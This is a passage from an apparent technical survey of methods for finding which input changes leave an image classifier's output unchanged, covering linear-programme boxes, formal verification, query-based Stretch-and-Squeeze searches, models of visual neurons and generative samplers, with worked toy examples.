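| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The second and third features both get the greatest possible width, so the map shows both as irrelevant. But the model uses the second feature, and raising it by 1 halves the margin. The box is correct for a linear model, since no combination of changes inside it puts the rival ahead. The mistake is to take full width as a sign that the model ignores the feature.

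The first feature's width is also misleading. The feature could rise by 0.5 if it changed alone, but changes to the second feature already use half the budget.

The conclusion about the second feature depends on the cap. With a cap of 3, that feature could rise by only 2, so its width would be 5, compared with 6 for the third feature. The gradient distinguishes the two features without a cap, because its entries for them are 0.5 and 0.

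### When the first-order approximation fails

The score *x*₁² + *x*₂² shows a different error. At the reference input (3, 4) the score is 25, and suppose the class stays the same up to 36, which leaves a margin of 11. The gradient is (6, 8), so the rises *v*₁ and *v*₂, each capped at 1, must satisfy 6*v*₁ + 8*v*₂ ≤ 11. The programme allows the first input to rise by 1, which uses 6 of the margin, and uses the remaining 5 for a rise of 0.625 in the second.

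The corner of this box, (4, 4.625), scores 37.39 and belongs to the other class, so not every change in the box is harmless. If the first input can rise by 1, the second can rise by only √20 − 4, or about 0.47.

A smaller cap can remove the error, but it also makes the map less informative. With a cap of 0.7, both inputs may rise by the full 0.7. The score at the corner is then 35.78 and the box is correct, but its equal widths don't show which input matters more. With a cap of 0.75, the programme still lets both inputs rise by the full amount, but the score at the corner is 36.63 and the class changes.

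### Soft constraints, shared patches and smoothing

One of the three adjustments Hara and colleagues made for photographs is a soft constraint, intended for classifiers with several similar classes. It adds an allowance *w* to every margin and subtracts *λw* from the objective. In the three-feature example, each extra unit of *w* lets the first feature rise by another 0.5. If *λ* is below 0.5, increasing *w* raises the objective, so every interval widens to the cap and the map is blank. If *λ* is above 0.5, the widths don't change.

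Shared patches give neighbouring pixels the same *u* and *v*, on the assumption that neighbours usually have similar importance. Each pixel can move independently within the shared interval, so the worst-case effect of widening a patch is the sum of its pixels' worst-case effects. If the first two features of the example formed a patch, this effect would be 2.5 per unit of widening, and each feature could rise by 0.4. The second feature, which looked irrelevant when it had its own interval, would now look exactly as important as the first.

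Smoothing repeats the first-order approximation at slightly noisy copies of the reference and requires the box to satisfy every resulting constraint. In the example with squares, suppose the noise moves the reference to (3.5, 4.5). The new constraint is 7*v*₁ + 9*v*₂ ≤ 11.5, which reduces the allowed rise in the second input from 0.625 to 0.5. The corner then scores 36.25, so the box is still wrong, but by less.

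### The masking test on VGG16

Hara and colleagues tested the method on VGG16 with 200 photographs of animals. They divided each colour channel into patches of 8 by 8 pixels, giving 2,352 per photograph, and set the cap at 0.1. A patch's relevance score was 2*δ* − *u* − *v*, so patches with narrow intervals scored highest. A smoothed version added constraints from nine noisy copies.

Hara and colleagues compared both versions with seven attribution methods (Gradient, GuidedBP, SmoothGrad, IntGrad, Occlusion, LRP and DeepLIFT), which also score pixels by their relevance to the predicted class. For each method, they turned the lowest-scoring pixels grey and counted the photographs whose predicted class changed. If the scores are good, many pixels can turn grey before the predicted class changes.

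With the box method, few answers changed even when grey replaced half the pixels. Replacing pixels with black or white gave similar results. On a photograph of a bear, the method marked the whole body as relevant, while the other methods highlighted only the head. Hara and colleagues suggested that changes to the body could also alter the class.

This test assesses the pixel ranking but doesn't check that the boxes are harmless. Turning a pixel grey can change its value by 0.5, five times the cap, and each grey image tests only one combination of changes. The patches may also have helped, because a network might tolerate solid grey squares better than scattered grey specks.

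### Sampling the box

Ikeno and Hara (2018), in *Maximizing Invariant Data Perturbation with Stochastic Optimization*, acknowledged that the linear programme can return a box that violates its own definition. They dropped the linear approximation and tested random points in the box instead. Each feature has a single width *w*ᵢ, which applies in both directions and starts at zero. The search then repeats these steps:

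1. Draw 32 random changes from the current box.
2. Run the changed images through the network and measure by how much any rival beats the original class.
3. Adjust the widths by gradient steps that increase their sum minus *λ* times the average violation.
4. Return any width below 0 or above 1 to that range.

In the same VGG16 test, almost no answers changed when half the pixels were grey, and the method consistently outperformed the linear programme. The method gave every pixel value its own width, so shared patches can't be the only reason such maps do well.

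Ikeno and Hara describe their method as solving the problem without approximation. That is true of the average violation over the whole box, but 32 samples can easily miss a violation confined to a corner. In the faulty box from the example with squares, only about 0.4% of the area belongs to the other class, so a batch of 32 random points would miss it about seven times in eight.

The problem is much worse for photographs. For a linear score with equal weights on 150,528 pixel values and a box with equal widths, the worst corner moves the score 672 times as far as a typical random point. The sampled search can therefore accept a box in which random changes are almost always harmless but carefully chosen ones are not.

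### Replacing the approximation with a proof

Formal verification uses bounds proven to hold throughout a region, so its upper bounds cannot underestimate the true score there, as a first-order approximation can. In the example with squares, a cap of 1 keeps *x*₁ between 2 and 4, where *x*₁² is at most 6*x*₁ − 8, and *x*₂ between 3 and 5, where *x*₂² is at most 8*x*₂ − 15. Adding these two linear bounds gives 6*x*₁ + 8*x*₂ − 23 as an upper bound on the score.

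At the reference, the bound is 27 and the true score is 25, so the budget shrinks from 11 to 9. Raising the first input by one unit still uses 6 of the budget, and raising the second by one unit still uses 8. The first input can rise by 1 and the second by 0.375, and the score at that corner is 35.14, which is below 36. The proven box is narrower than it could be, since the second input could have risen by 0.47.

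Verifiers compute similar bounds for whole networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The verifier first replaces each ReLU that might be either on or off with a simpler shape that contains all its possible outputs. If the bounds are too loose to prove that the class stays the same, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen ReLU on and one with it off. Each case has tighter bounds, but repeated splitting can make the number of cases grow exponentially.

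*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses proven bounds in a calculation much like Hara and colleagues' programme. It either lets a feature vary by the full ±*ε* or holds it fixed, and tries to free as many features as possible. This is a knapsack problem, because each freed feature uses up part of the margin over every rival class. Finding the best set is computationally hard when there are more than two classes, so *FAME* uses a greedy rule that starts with the features that use the least margin.

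They also warn against freeing features based on separate tests, because two features can each be irrelevant alone but critical together. In the example with squares and *ε* = 1, moving only the first input gives a score of at most 32, and moving only the second gives at most 34. Moving both can give 41, which changes the class.

### Freeing one pixel at a time

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, account for joint effects by testing each pixel together with all those already freed:

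1. Start with no free pixels.
2. Take the next pixel. Ask a verifier whether the class stays the same when this pixel and all the free ones vary by up to *ε* while the rest stay fixed.
3. If the verifier proves that it does, free the pixel. If the verifier finds a counterexample or reaches its time limit, keep the pixel fixed.
4. Continue until every pixel has had its turn.

The fixed pixels form the explanation. As long as they keep their values, no combination of changes of up to *ε* in the free pixels can alter the answer.

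The order of testing affects which pixels become free. In the example with squares, whichever input comes first becomes free and the other stays fixed. Wu and colleagues started with the pixels to which the network's confidence was least sensitive. On MNIST, this left an average of 181 of the 784 pixels fixed, compared with 294 for a random order.

The result also depends on *ε*. For one handwritten 0, every pixel was free at an *ε* of 1% of the pixel range. Wu and colleagues repeated the procedure at *ε* values from 100% down to 5% and coloured each pixel by the largest *ε* at which it was free. Unlike a single run, the resulting map shows degrees of tolerance.

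A proof removes the approximation error, but the method can still wrongly label a feature irrelevant. In the three-feature example with *ε* = 1, VeriX frees the second feature along with the third, although the model uses the second. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that such guarantees apply only to the predicted class, so the model's confidence may still vary widely among the inputs they cover.

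### The cost of proof and the largest networks

The original VeriX took about 175 seconds per MNIST image with *ε* at 5%, and 854 seconds per traffic sign with *ε* at only 0.5%. Anchors, an established explanation method without such guarantees, took 13 seconds per MNIST image and 26 per traffic sign.

Wu and colleagues also tried a verifier that computes bounds without splitting into cases. The time per MNIST image fell to 106 seconds, but the average number of fixed pixels rose from 181 to 331. The guarantee still held, because the procedure keeps a pixel fixed whenever the verifier cannot prove that changing it is harmless. On traffic signs, the simpler verifier saved no time.

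*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, which produces smaller explanations in less time. It tests batches of pixels together and halves a batch when the proof fails. For a small convolutional network that reads traffic signs, Boumazouza and colleagues found that VeriX+ took 185 seconds on average and FAME took 7.4 seconds. FAME also kept slightly fewer pixels fixed, 322 compared with 338, but it did not guarantee that every one of them needed to be fixed.

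Boumazouza and colleagues then tried ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. One round of FAME freed only 5 or 6 of the 1,024 pixels for changes of up to 2/255, because the bounds were too loose. Repeated rounds, which recomputed the bounds over smaller regions, freed an average of 476.

As of 2026, the largest network with verified explanations appears to be one that De Palma and colleagues explained using their FaVeX algorithm. It has seven layers, about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters. The table gives averages over three images from each data set. The standard procedure keeps an undecided pixel fixed during later tests, but their new version lets it vary, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

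| Data set and *ε* | Treatment of undecided pixels | Pixels with a counterexample | Undecided pixels | Hours per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.25 | Fixed | 0 | 452 | 4.0 |
| MNIST, 0.25 | May vary | 207 | 249 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Fixed | 0 | 731 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | May vary | 467 | 266 | 1.8 |

With the new version, about 327 of the 784 MNIST pixels were free on average, so the proof covers large simultaneous changes to over 40% of the image. Some of the 249 undecided pixels may also have been safe to free.

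This network came from research on training networks to be provably robust, and an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to verify. Its inputs are also small, with a CIFAR-10 picture having about 2% as many values as a photograph in Hara and colleagues' VGG16 test.

### Proven intervals and larger regions

VeriX and FAME give every free pixel the same interval and hold the other pixels fixed. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) instead gives each fixed feature an interval and widens it as far as a proof allows. The method moves each end of the interval outwards in small steps and checks the guarantee after every step.

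They illustrate it with a rule for grading students. The final score is the larger of the research project mark and a weighted average of the quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%). A score of at least 7 but less than 9 earns a B. One student has 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project. Fixing only the quiz and project marks guarantees a B, because the project mark keeps the score at 8 or above and full marks on the exam and homework would raise the average to only 8.5.

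The wider explanation allows any quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and any project mark from 7 to 8.8. The exact upper limits are just under 6.67 and 9, so searching in steps makes both ranges slightly narrower than they could be. Izza and colleagues applied the method to decision lists, tree ensembles and models whose output never falls as an input rises, but not to neural networks.

*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) extended the idea to small ReLU networks. Its Onestep method uses an optimiser to find each end of an interval directly. But widening one feature's interval fully can leave little room for the others. In the example with squares and no cap, the first input could rise by 1.47, and then the second couldn't rise at all. The paper's Twostep method limits early expansions to leave room for later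 ones. Its explanations covered up to 72.6% more cases than Onestep's, but took 55.65% more computing time.

Even the best box fits a curved or slanted boundary poorly. In the example with squares, the inputs that keep the class form a disc of radius 6, and the largest square inside it covers only 64% of its area. Certified pre-image methods approximate such a region with many flat-sided pieces. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) computes linear bounds on the network, then repeatedly splits the problem to improve the fit. A user can stop the splitting at any time and still have a valid result.

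*PREMAP* (2024) approximates the set of inputs within a chosen region that give a chosen output. It maximises the volume of an under-approximation, which contains only such inputs, and minimises the volume of an over-approximation, which contains all of them. Inputs inside the over-approximation but outside the under-approximation remain undecided.

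## Searching with queries alone

Stretch-and-Squeeze, which Tausani and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, uses only a network's responses to images. It submits one image per query, measures how strongly the network responds, and uses many such measurements to choose the next images. It doesn't need the network's weights, as formal proofs do, or its gradients, as most of the other searches do.

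### Evolving a short code

The search changes a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, instead of changing pixels directly. A pretrained image generator turns each code into a picture. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 37 times as many numbers as the code. Random changes to the code can produce new shapes, colours and textures, whereas random changes to pixels mostly produce speckle, so each query can provide more information.

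An evolutionary optimiser called CMA-ES chooses the codes. It keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over codes, with a centre and a spread in each direction, and improves it as follows:

1. Draw 50 codes from the distribution and turn them into images.
2. Feed the images to the network. Record each image's distance from the reference and the change in the target unit's response.
3. Rank the 50 codes on both measurements.
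4. Use the best 15 codes to update the centre and spread, so that the next codes are more likely to resemble them.
5. Repeat for up to 500 rounds.

The target is usually an output unit, such as the one that gives the logit for "cup". For the main test, Tausani and colleagues made each unit's reference image with 500 rounds of XDREAM, an earlier evolutionary search for images that strongly excite a unit. Neurophysiologists have also used XDREAM on living neurons.

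### Ranking on two objectives

Let *x*\* be the reference image, *A*(*x*) the pixel values or activations at a chosen stage of the network, and *u*(*x*) the response of the target unit. An invariance search minimises two quantities at once:

- **Stretch:** −‖*A*(*x*) − *A*(*x*\*)‖, which falls as the image moves away from the reference at the chosen stage.
- **Squeeze:** |*u*(*x*) − *u*(*x*\*)|, which falls as the unit's response approaches its response to the reference.

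The method sorts the 50 images into Pareto fronts, which ranks them without weighting these quantities. The first front contains the Pareto-optimal images, the second contains those that become Pareto-optimal once the first is removed, and so on.

The circle example, with score *x*₁² + *x*₂² and reference (3, 4), shows how this works for five candidates. Flipping the sign of both objectives is enough to turn the search into an attack, which looks for a small distance and a large change in the response.

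| Candidate | Distance from reference | Change in score | Front in invariance search | Front in attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, −4) | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| (−4, −5) | 11.4 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| (−6, −8) | 15 | 75 | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 6) | 3.6 | 11 | 3 | 1 |

The method also orders the candidates within each front. In an invariance search, it puts those with the smallest change in response first, because Tausani and colleagues found it hard to reach the reference response while increasing the distance. The point (−3, −4) therefore ranks first of the five. In an attack, it orders them randomly, which keeps the search from settling too early on one kind of attack.

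The search needs both objectives. With the squeeze objective alone, the images excited the unit but were about as far from the reference as the random starting images. With the stretch objective alone, they moved far from the reference but excited the unit no more than the random starting images did.

### What the search reads and how many queries it uses

When the search stretches pixel values, it needs only the target unit's numerical response. A service that returned only the winning label would not provide enough information. Stretching a hidden layer also requires that layer's activations, because the distance is now measured between them.

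The search can work with a small sample of these activations. Tausani and colleagues used a middle layer with 200,704 units and a late layer with 25,088. When they read only 1,000 or even 100 randomly chosen units, the search found changes similar to those it found with the whole layer. This matters for experiments on brains, where electrodes and microscopes record only a fraction of the neurons in an area.

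A full run of 500 rounds, with 50 images per round, uses 25,000 queries and took about two minutes on one graphics processor. Feather and colleagues used almost as many gradient steps, 24,000, to make one metamer, while Level Set Traversal used at most 400 rounds. The main test had 770 invariance runs, so it could have used up to 19 million queries, not counting those needed to make the reference images.

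The rule for stopping early requires extra queries. A run stops when at least 90% of the current images excite the unit as much as the most effective of about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, so the unit's responses to all those photographs have to be recorded first. Even with this rule, 63% of the pixel-stretching runs on the adversarially trained network and 87% of those on the standard one continued to the 500-round limit.

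### How far the images moved

The main test used 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with ten invariance runs and ten attacks for each unit. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across units.

| | Invariance search | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance from reference | 271 ± 32 | 72 ± 12 |
| Loss of response | 34% ± 11% | 111% ± 7% |

With pixel values between 0 and 1, an all-black image and an all-white one are 388 apart. A distance of 271 therefore corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.70 per pixel value. Two ImageNet photographs of the same class are typically about 143 apart.

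The attacks were also large, 24 times the limit of 3 used in the network's adversarial training. Tausani and colleagues attribute the size to the network's robustness and to their strict goal of silencing the unit, not merely changing the network's answer. A loss of more than 100% means the unit's output fell below zero.

### Whether losing a third of the response counts as invariance

The average image from Stretch-and-Squeeze keeps 66% of the peak response, which is a loose match. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on models of mouse neurons and required every image to keep at least 85%.

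The loss looks worse than it would against an ordinary photograph because the reference is a synthetic image designed to excite the unit as much as possible, and few other images excite it as much. The pixel-stretching runs that reached the round limit ended, on average, at 85% of the unit's response to its most effective photograph. Most of the invariant images, across all depths, produced responses in the top 0.1% of those to natural images.

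Tausani and colleagues repeated the test with photographs as references, using ten for each of 12 units. This time the search moved far from the reference while keeping about the same response. The main test shows that very different images can excite a unit strongly, but it is weaker evidence that the unit ignores the differences between them, because a third of the response depended on those differences.

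Affine changes moved the reference less far than the search did, but this comparison needs similar care because the search maximises pixel distance. Turning a dark background light is an easy way to gain distance, and a rotation can't do this because it mostly rearranges the existing pixels.

### Stretching at three depths

The search finds different changes depending on where it measures the stretch. Stretching pixel values changed the size of objects as well as brightness and contrast. Among the deeper layers, changes in texture and colour came mainly from stretching a middle layer, and changes in viewpoint and number of objects from stretching a late one.

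These descriptions come from looking at the images, so Tausani and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell which of the three stages had produced each image, using the image's pixels reduced to a few tens of numbers. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time for the adversarially trained network and almost always for the standard one, compared with a third of the time for guessing. The three stages therefore lead to systematically different images, although this doesn't confirm the verbal descriptions.

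For one output unit, which responds to chickadees, the search produced 500 images at each depth. A method that allows for curved surfaces estimated that these images spanned between 10 and 30 dimensions, compared with 150,527 for the whole level set. The estimate covers only the extreme images that the search returns, whereas the level set includes every image to which the unit gives the same response.

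The method also works for units in hidden layers, whose preferred features nobody knows in advance. Tausani and colleagues targeted 50 units in each of two layers and stretched the pixels. Across several runs for the same unit, some part of the image stayed similar while the rest changed freely, which showed where the feature was and how much it could vary.

### What people and other networks recognised

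Tausani and colleagues tested whether people could still recognise the right object in the invariant images. They started from photographs of 12 ImageNet classes, including goldfish, candles and minibuses, and made invariant images at all three depths for a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. Twenty-five people recruited online each classified 540 images, which also included the photographs and the images that most excited each class's unit. Each image appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a brief blank screen and a patch of noise. With 12 possible answers, guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

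People recognised more of the images from the adversarially trained network, though this advantage shrank as stretching was applied at deeper stages. Their accuracy on that network's images was highest with pixel stretching and fell at each deeper stage. For the standard network, late-layer stretching gave the most recognisable images, and pixel and middle-layer stretching did not differ significantly.

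The most exciting images alone would not have revealed this. People recognised the ones from the adversarially trained network about as well as they recognised photographs, which could suggest that its output units respond to the same features people use.

Six other network architectures, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version, classified the same kinds of images. Tausani and colleagues also gave these networks metamers made from the same photographs. The table shows the average percentage each group of observers got right.

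| Source network and stage | Invariant images, standard observers | Invariant images, adversarially trained observers | Metamers, standard observers | Metamers, adversarially trained observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, pixels | 40 | 22 | 100 | 99 |
| Standard, middle | 48 | 26 | 94 | 88 |
| Standard, late | 78 | 64 | 31 | 12 |
| Adversarial, pixels | 84 | 94 | 100 | 99 |
| Adversarial, middle | 72 | 86 | 100 | 99 |
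| Adversarial, late | 72 | 89 | 99 | 99 |

Accuracy rises much more for the standard network than it falls for the adversarially trained one. With adversarially trained observers, the fall from the pixels to the late layer is only five points, and accuracy is slightly higher for the late layer than for the middle one. With standard observers, the standard network's late-layer images were more recognisable than the adversarially trained network's by the final stage, at 78% compared with 72%. Tausani and colleagues found similar trends in images made with ResNet-18 and VGG16.

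The fall doesn't occur with every kind of adversarial training. The network in the main test was trained on attacks of limited total length. Another ResNet-50 was trained on attacks that limited the change to each pixel value, and other networks trained in the same way recognised its late-layer images at least as well as its pixel-stretched ones. No people took part in this test, so the networks may agree because they share invariances that people lack.

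Two vision transformers, one trained on ImageNet and one trained with CLIP to match images with captions, gave a different pattern again. Their pixel-stretched images were hard for other networks to recognise. Images from the middle and late layers were easier and looked much alike, perhaps because transformers combine information from the whole image earlier than convolutional networks do. The CLIP version's images were slightly easier to recognise than the ImageNet version's. This test had no human participants either.

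### Why metamers show a different trend

For standard networks, metamers become harder to recognise towards the late layers, while images from Stretch-and-Squeeze become easier. A metamer has to match the reference at the chosen layer but can vary in anything that earlier stages discard. Stretch-and-Squeeze instead makes that layer's activations as different as possible from the reference's and preserves only the response of a later unit.

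In the toy network with two inputs and a ReLU layer, the reference (2, −1) has hidden values (2, 0), and the first logit is their sum. Any point (2, *t*) with *t* at or below zero is a metamer of the hidden layer. A search that maximises the change in the inputs while preserving the logit can move along this ray as far as the input range allows. If the search maximises the change in the hidden values instead, moving along the ray doesn't help, because those values stay the same. It has to find hidden values of (0, 2), which are as far from (2, 0) as possible with the same sum.

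This may explain the opposite trends. Pixel stretching rewards every visible change that a standard network's unit tolerates, including changes that ruin the picture for people. Late-layer stretching doesn't reward changes that the late layer ignores, so the generator's bias towards natural images may keep those changes out. In an adversarially trained network, the late layers may represent more of what people see, so stretching them would change the object's appearance more. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

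Tausani and colleagues emphasise distance instead. Metamers stay near the reference in the chosen layer, whereas they stretch their images as far from it as the unit's tolerance allows. In the late layer of the adversarially trained network, the average distance from the reference was 8 for metamers and 406 for the stretched images, compared with 239 between photographs of the same class.

The standard network fits this account less well. Its late-layer metamers were 357 units from their references, almost as far as photographs of the same class are from each other (385). Either the search failed to match the activations, or Tausani and colleagues matched them at one point in the network and measured the distances at another. The images may therefore not be true metamers of the layer where the distances were measured.

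### What the image generator leaves out

Tausani and colleagues call their method unbiased, meaning that nobody has to choose the transformations in advance. But they also say that the generator strongly biases the search towards natural-looking images. The search can return only images that the generator can produce, and with 4,096 numbers in the code, these make up a tiny part of the space of all images.

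Because of the generator's bias, images from Stretch-and-Squeeze lack the fine, high-frequency patterns usually found in images made to excite units of standard networks. Tausani and colleagues chose an older generator because newer ones, such as diffusion models, are even more strongly biased and might add realistic details that early and middle layers don't represent. They did not report results from a second generator.

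Nanda and colleagues' experiments with regularisers showed how much a preference for natural-looking images can raise recognition scores. Late layers of a standard network might respond to many noise-like images as they do to the original image, but this generator cannot produce such images. The 78% recognition score therefore describes only the natural-looking part of the invariance. Using the same generator for every network makes comparisons fairer, but the generator may still miss more of one network's strange invariances than another's.

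### Gradient searches on models of neurons

Tausani and colleagues tested Stretch-and-Squeeze only on artificial networks. Running 25,000 queries on a living neuron would be hard, because recording time is limited and responses to the same image vary between presentations. In the recordings used in *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex* (Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues, 2025), macaques saw at most 15,000 different images per session.

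The alternative is to record a neuron's responses to several thousand images, train a network to predict them, and run a gradient search on that network. The search can then run for as many steps as necessary without the animal. But it finds the model's invariances, so an error in the model can look like an invariance of the neuron.

Cadena, Weis and colleagues developed a search that later studies of neurons adapted (*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, 2018). It optimises a batch of images together, rewarding strong responses, natural-looking images and a large distance between the two most similar images in the batch. They tested it on a model of a complex cell, a type of neuron in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of a certain width and angle regardless of their position, or phase, within a small area.

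Repeating an ordinary search from different starting points can miss this invariance. The model responded to every phase with at least 80% of its maximum, but responded slightly more to one phase than to the others. Four of six images ended at that phase without the distance reward, while a suitable reward spread the six evenly over all the phases.

Maximising the smallest distance matters because maximising the average could put half the images at one phase and half at the opposite one. Stretch-and-Squeeze pushes images away from the reference but has no term that pushes them away from one another. It relies on random starting points for variety.

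Cadena and colleagues also fixed the permitted loss in advance. For VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, they used the largest distance reward that kept the average response above 90% of the maximum. This at least doubled the smallest distance between images for all 256 units in one layer, and raised it a hundredfold for some. Units with random weights showed much less invariance, so most of the invariance came from training.

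Ding and colleagues applied the idea to the primary visual cortex of mice. For each modelled neuron, they searched for 20 images whose pixels differed as much as possible but which each produced at least 85% of the peak response. Many neurons responded strongly to a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view combined with any crop of a particular texture in the other part. The search produced similar images when they changed the starting images, the distance measure or the design of the model. They also tested the predictions in the living neurons.

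A batch of images still gives only isolated points. Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues instead trained a small network to produce a continuous family of images, in *Learning invariance manifolds of visual sensory neurons*. In the version Bashiri and colleagues used, the network takes a pixel's position and an extra number *z* between 0 and 2π, and returns the pixel's brightness. Changing *z* changes the whole image smoothly. For the circle with a score of 25, the equivalent is the formula (5 cos *z*, 5 sin *z*), which reaches every point on the circle.

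Training rewards images that strongly excite the modelled neuron. It also rewards similar images for nearby values of *z* and different images for distant ones, so the family can't collapse into a single picture. Bashiri and colleagues then shifted, rotated, stretched or skewed each family to see how strongly it could excite other neurons. If neuron A's family excites neuron B almost as much as B's own best image does, B probably shares A's invariance.

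The converse may not hold. For example, a complex cell responds to the single pattern that a simple cell prefers, but the simple cell doesn't respond to all the phases that the complex cell accepts. Grouping 36 simulated neurons by these responses recovered all six types. Grouping 100 modelled macaque neurons the same way produced five groups, the two largest of which were simple and complex cells.

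To check that the families didn't depend on one model, Bashiri and colleagues trained a second model with a different architecture on the same neurons. On average, families learned from the first model excited the corresponding neurons in the second 89% as strongly as families learned from the second model itself. But both models learned from the same recordings, so they could share an error. The method used only one extra number, *z*, so it could follow a neuron's tolerance along a single curve of images but could not vary two features independently.

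## From single examples to samplers and named transformations

A metamer or a stretched image shows that a network responds almost identically to two particular inputs. It doesn't show which other inputs would also match, what they have in common, or how to make the same kind of change to a new photograph while barely changing the network's response. In the circle example, where the score is *x*₁² + *x*₂², each search returned a single point, and collecting such points doesn't give us the rule that connects them.

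Researchers have tried two ways to describe more of the set. Some train a generative model that produces any number of matching images, like a program that draws random points from the circle. Others look for a transformation with adjustable parameters, such as "rotate by any angle", that turns any input into its equivalents.

### Sampling what a layer discards

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, built a sampler from two additional networks and left the network under study unchanged. One is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code (usually 128 numbers) and reconstructs the image from it. The code has to describe the whole image, including whatever the layer under study discards. Researchers need to train the autoencoder only once for each collection of images and can then use it to study any layer.

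The other is an invertible network, which can run forwards or backwards without losing information. It takes the code and the layer's activations *z* and returns a list of numbers *v* describing what *z* leaves out. When run backwards, it takes *z* and *v* and returns the code.

Its building blocks are simple to invert. Each block splits its input in two and uses one half, together with *z*, to compute a multiplier and an offset for the other. If the halves are 3 and 4, and the 4 and *z* give a multiplier of 2 and an offset of 1, the 3 becomes 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. In reverse, the block computes the same multiplier and offset from the unchanged 4 and *z*, and recovers (7 − 1) / 2 = 3.

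Training makes *v* follow a standard bell-shaped distribution, whatever the value of *z*. Apart from a constant, the loss for each image is:

½‖*v*‖² − log |det *J*|

Here *J* is the Jacobian of the map from the code to *v*. The first term pulls *v* towards zero, and the second stops the network from achieving this by squeezing all codes together. If *v* has the same distribution for every *z*, it contains no information about *z*, so it describes only what the layer discarded. Sampling then takes four steps:

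1. Feed a reference image to the network under study and record *z*.
2. Draw a random *v* from the bell-shaped distribution.
3. Run the invertible network backwards to turn *z* and *v* into a code.
4. Decode the code into an image.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 gives images that should share the same *z* and differ in everything else.

### What the samples showed

Rombach and colleagues applied the sampler to FaceNet, which converts photographs of faces into lists of numbers that are close together when the photographs show the same person. They drew 250 samples for each of 100 photographs at several layers. The variation among the samples grew roughly exponentially with depth, and pose changed more in samples from deeper layers. But glasses stayed in place at every layer, which suggests that FaceNet uses them to identify people.

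They also tested this more directly by editing photographs to change one attribute at a time, such as hair colour, age or glasses. FaceNet's output was particularly sensitive to glasses and gender, so the network may fail to recognise people who have just put on glasses.

Rombach and colleagues also ran an experiment where the right invariance was known in advance. ColorMNIST contains handwritten digits with random foreground and background colours, so a digit classifier should ignore colour. They attached samplers to a small classifier, SqueezeNet, at 20 points during its training, and measured the percentage of variation in each attribute that the layer's activations explained.

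| Attribute | After 4,000 training steps | After 36,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 2.57% | 36.08% |
| Background colour | 38.44% | 2.76% |

Early in training, samples with the same activations had similar backgrounds but showed different digits. Later, they mostly showed the same digit on different backgrounds.

Because *v* is explicit, researchers can also hold it fixed and change *z*. Rombach and colleagues used a photograph of a Siamese cat, altered by an attack so that a ResNet-101 labelled it "mountain lion". They combined the attacked image's activations with the original image's *v* and decoded the result at successive layers. The decoded cat looked more like a mountain lion at deeper layers, showing how the attack's effect grew through the network.

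### Inverting the logits in one pass

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, trained a generator to turn an ImageNet classifier's logits into an image. The generator takes the 1,000 logits and 120 random numbers and produces a 64-by-64-pixel image in a single forward pass. A second network, the discriminator, learns to classify whether an image looks real and whether it matches the logits, and the generator learns to produce images that pass both tests.

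Besides the class, the reconstructions generally preserved colours, textures and backgrounds, but often not exact positions, the number of objects or left-right orientation. Changing the random numbers changed pose, size and position, and often produced mirror images but never upside-down ones. These changes were larger for a standard ResNet-152 than for an adversarially trained one. Four people compared reconstructions from the two networks and judged the adversarially trained network's to be closer to the original 76.5% of the time.

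The method also showed how a reconstruction changes when the same number is added to every logit, which doesn't affect the class probabilities. For the adversarially trained network, the main changes were in contrast and sharpness. Teterwak and colleagues then changed the brightness of real photographs and looked for the single number that, when added to every logit, best cancelled the effect. This number rose with brightness. The logits therefore contain some information about brightness that is lost when the network converts them into probabilities.

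### What comes from the sampler's training data

A sampler reflects both the network under study and the images used to train the sampler. If the circle sampler had been trained only on points with two positive coordinates, it would return points from only one quarter of the circle. The score would be the same on the other three quarters, but the samples wouldn't show it.

Rombach and colleagues chose this restriction because they wanted only images that were likely under the autoencoder's training distribution. They explicitly excluded unnatural images such as adversarial examples, so their sampler can't reveal the noise-like metamers that Feather and colleagues found in late layers. Its images look realistic at every depth partly because the decoder has learned to produce realistic images.

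The training data can also make a layer seem to preserve something it discards. Suppose a layer records only whether a face is male, and all the bearded faces in the training data are male. Every sample for a female face would be beardless, even though the layer contains no separate information about beards. Rombach and colleagues saw a similar dependence in their image editor, where changing the beard setting had no effect on female faces. The editing test makes the finding about glasses more convincing than the samples alone would, but the edited images come from the same kind of decoder.

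In a test of texture bias, a sampler for a standard ResNet-50 was given a patch of pure texture and produced recognisable objects of the corresponding class. This supports the idea that the network represents a texture much as it represents the whole object. But the sampler's decoder, an ImageNet-trained image generator called BigGAN, supplied the shapes, so the samples don't show that the network inferred a shape from the patch.

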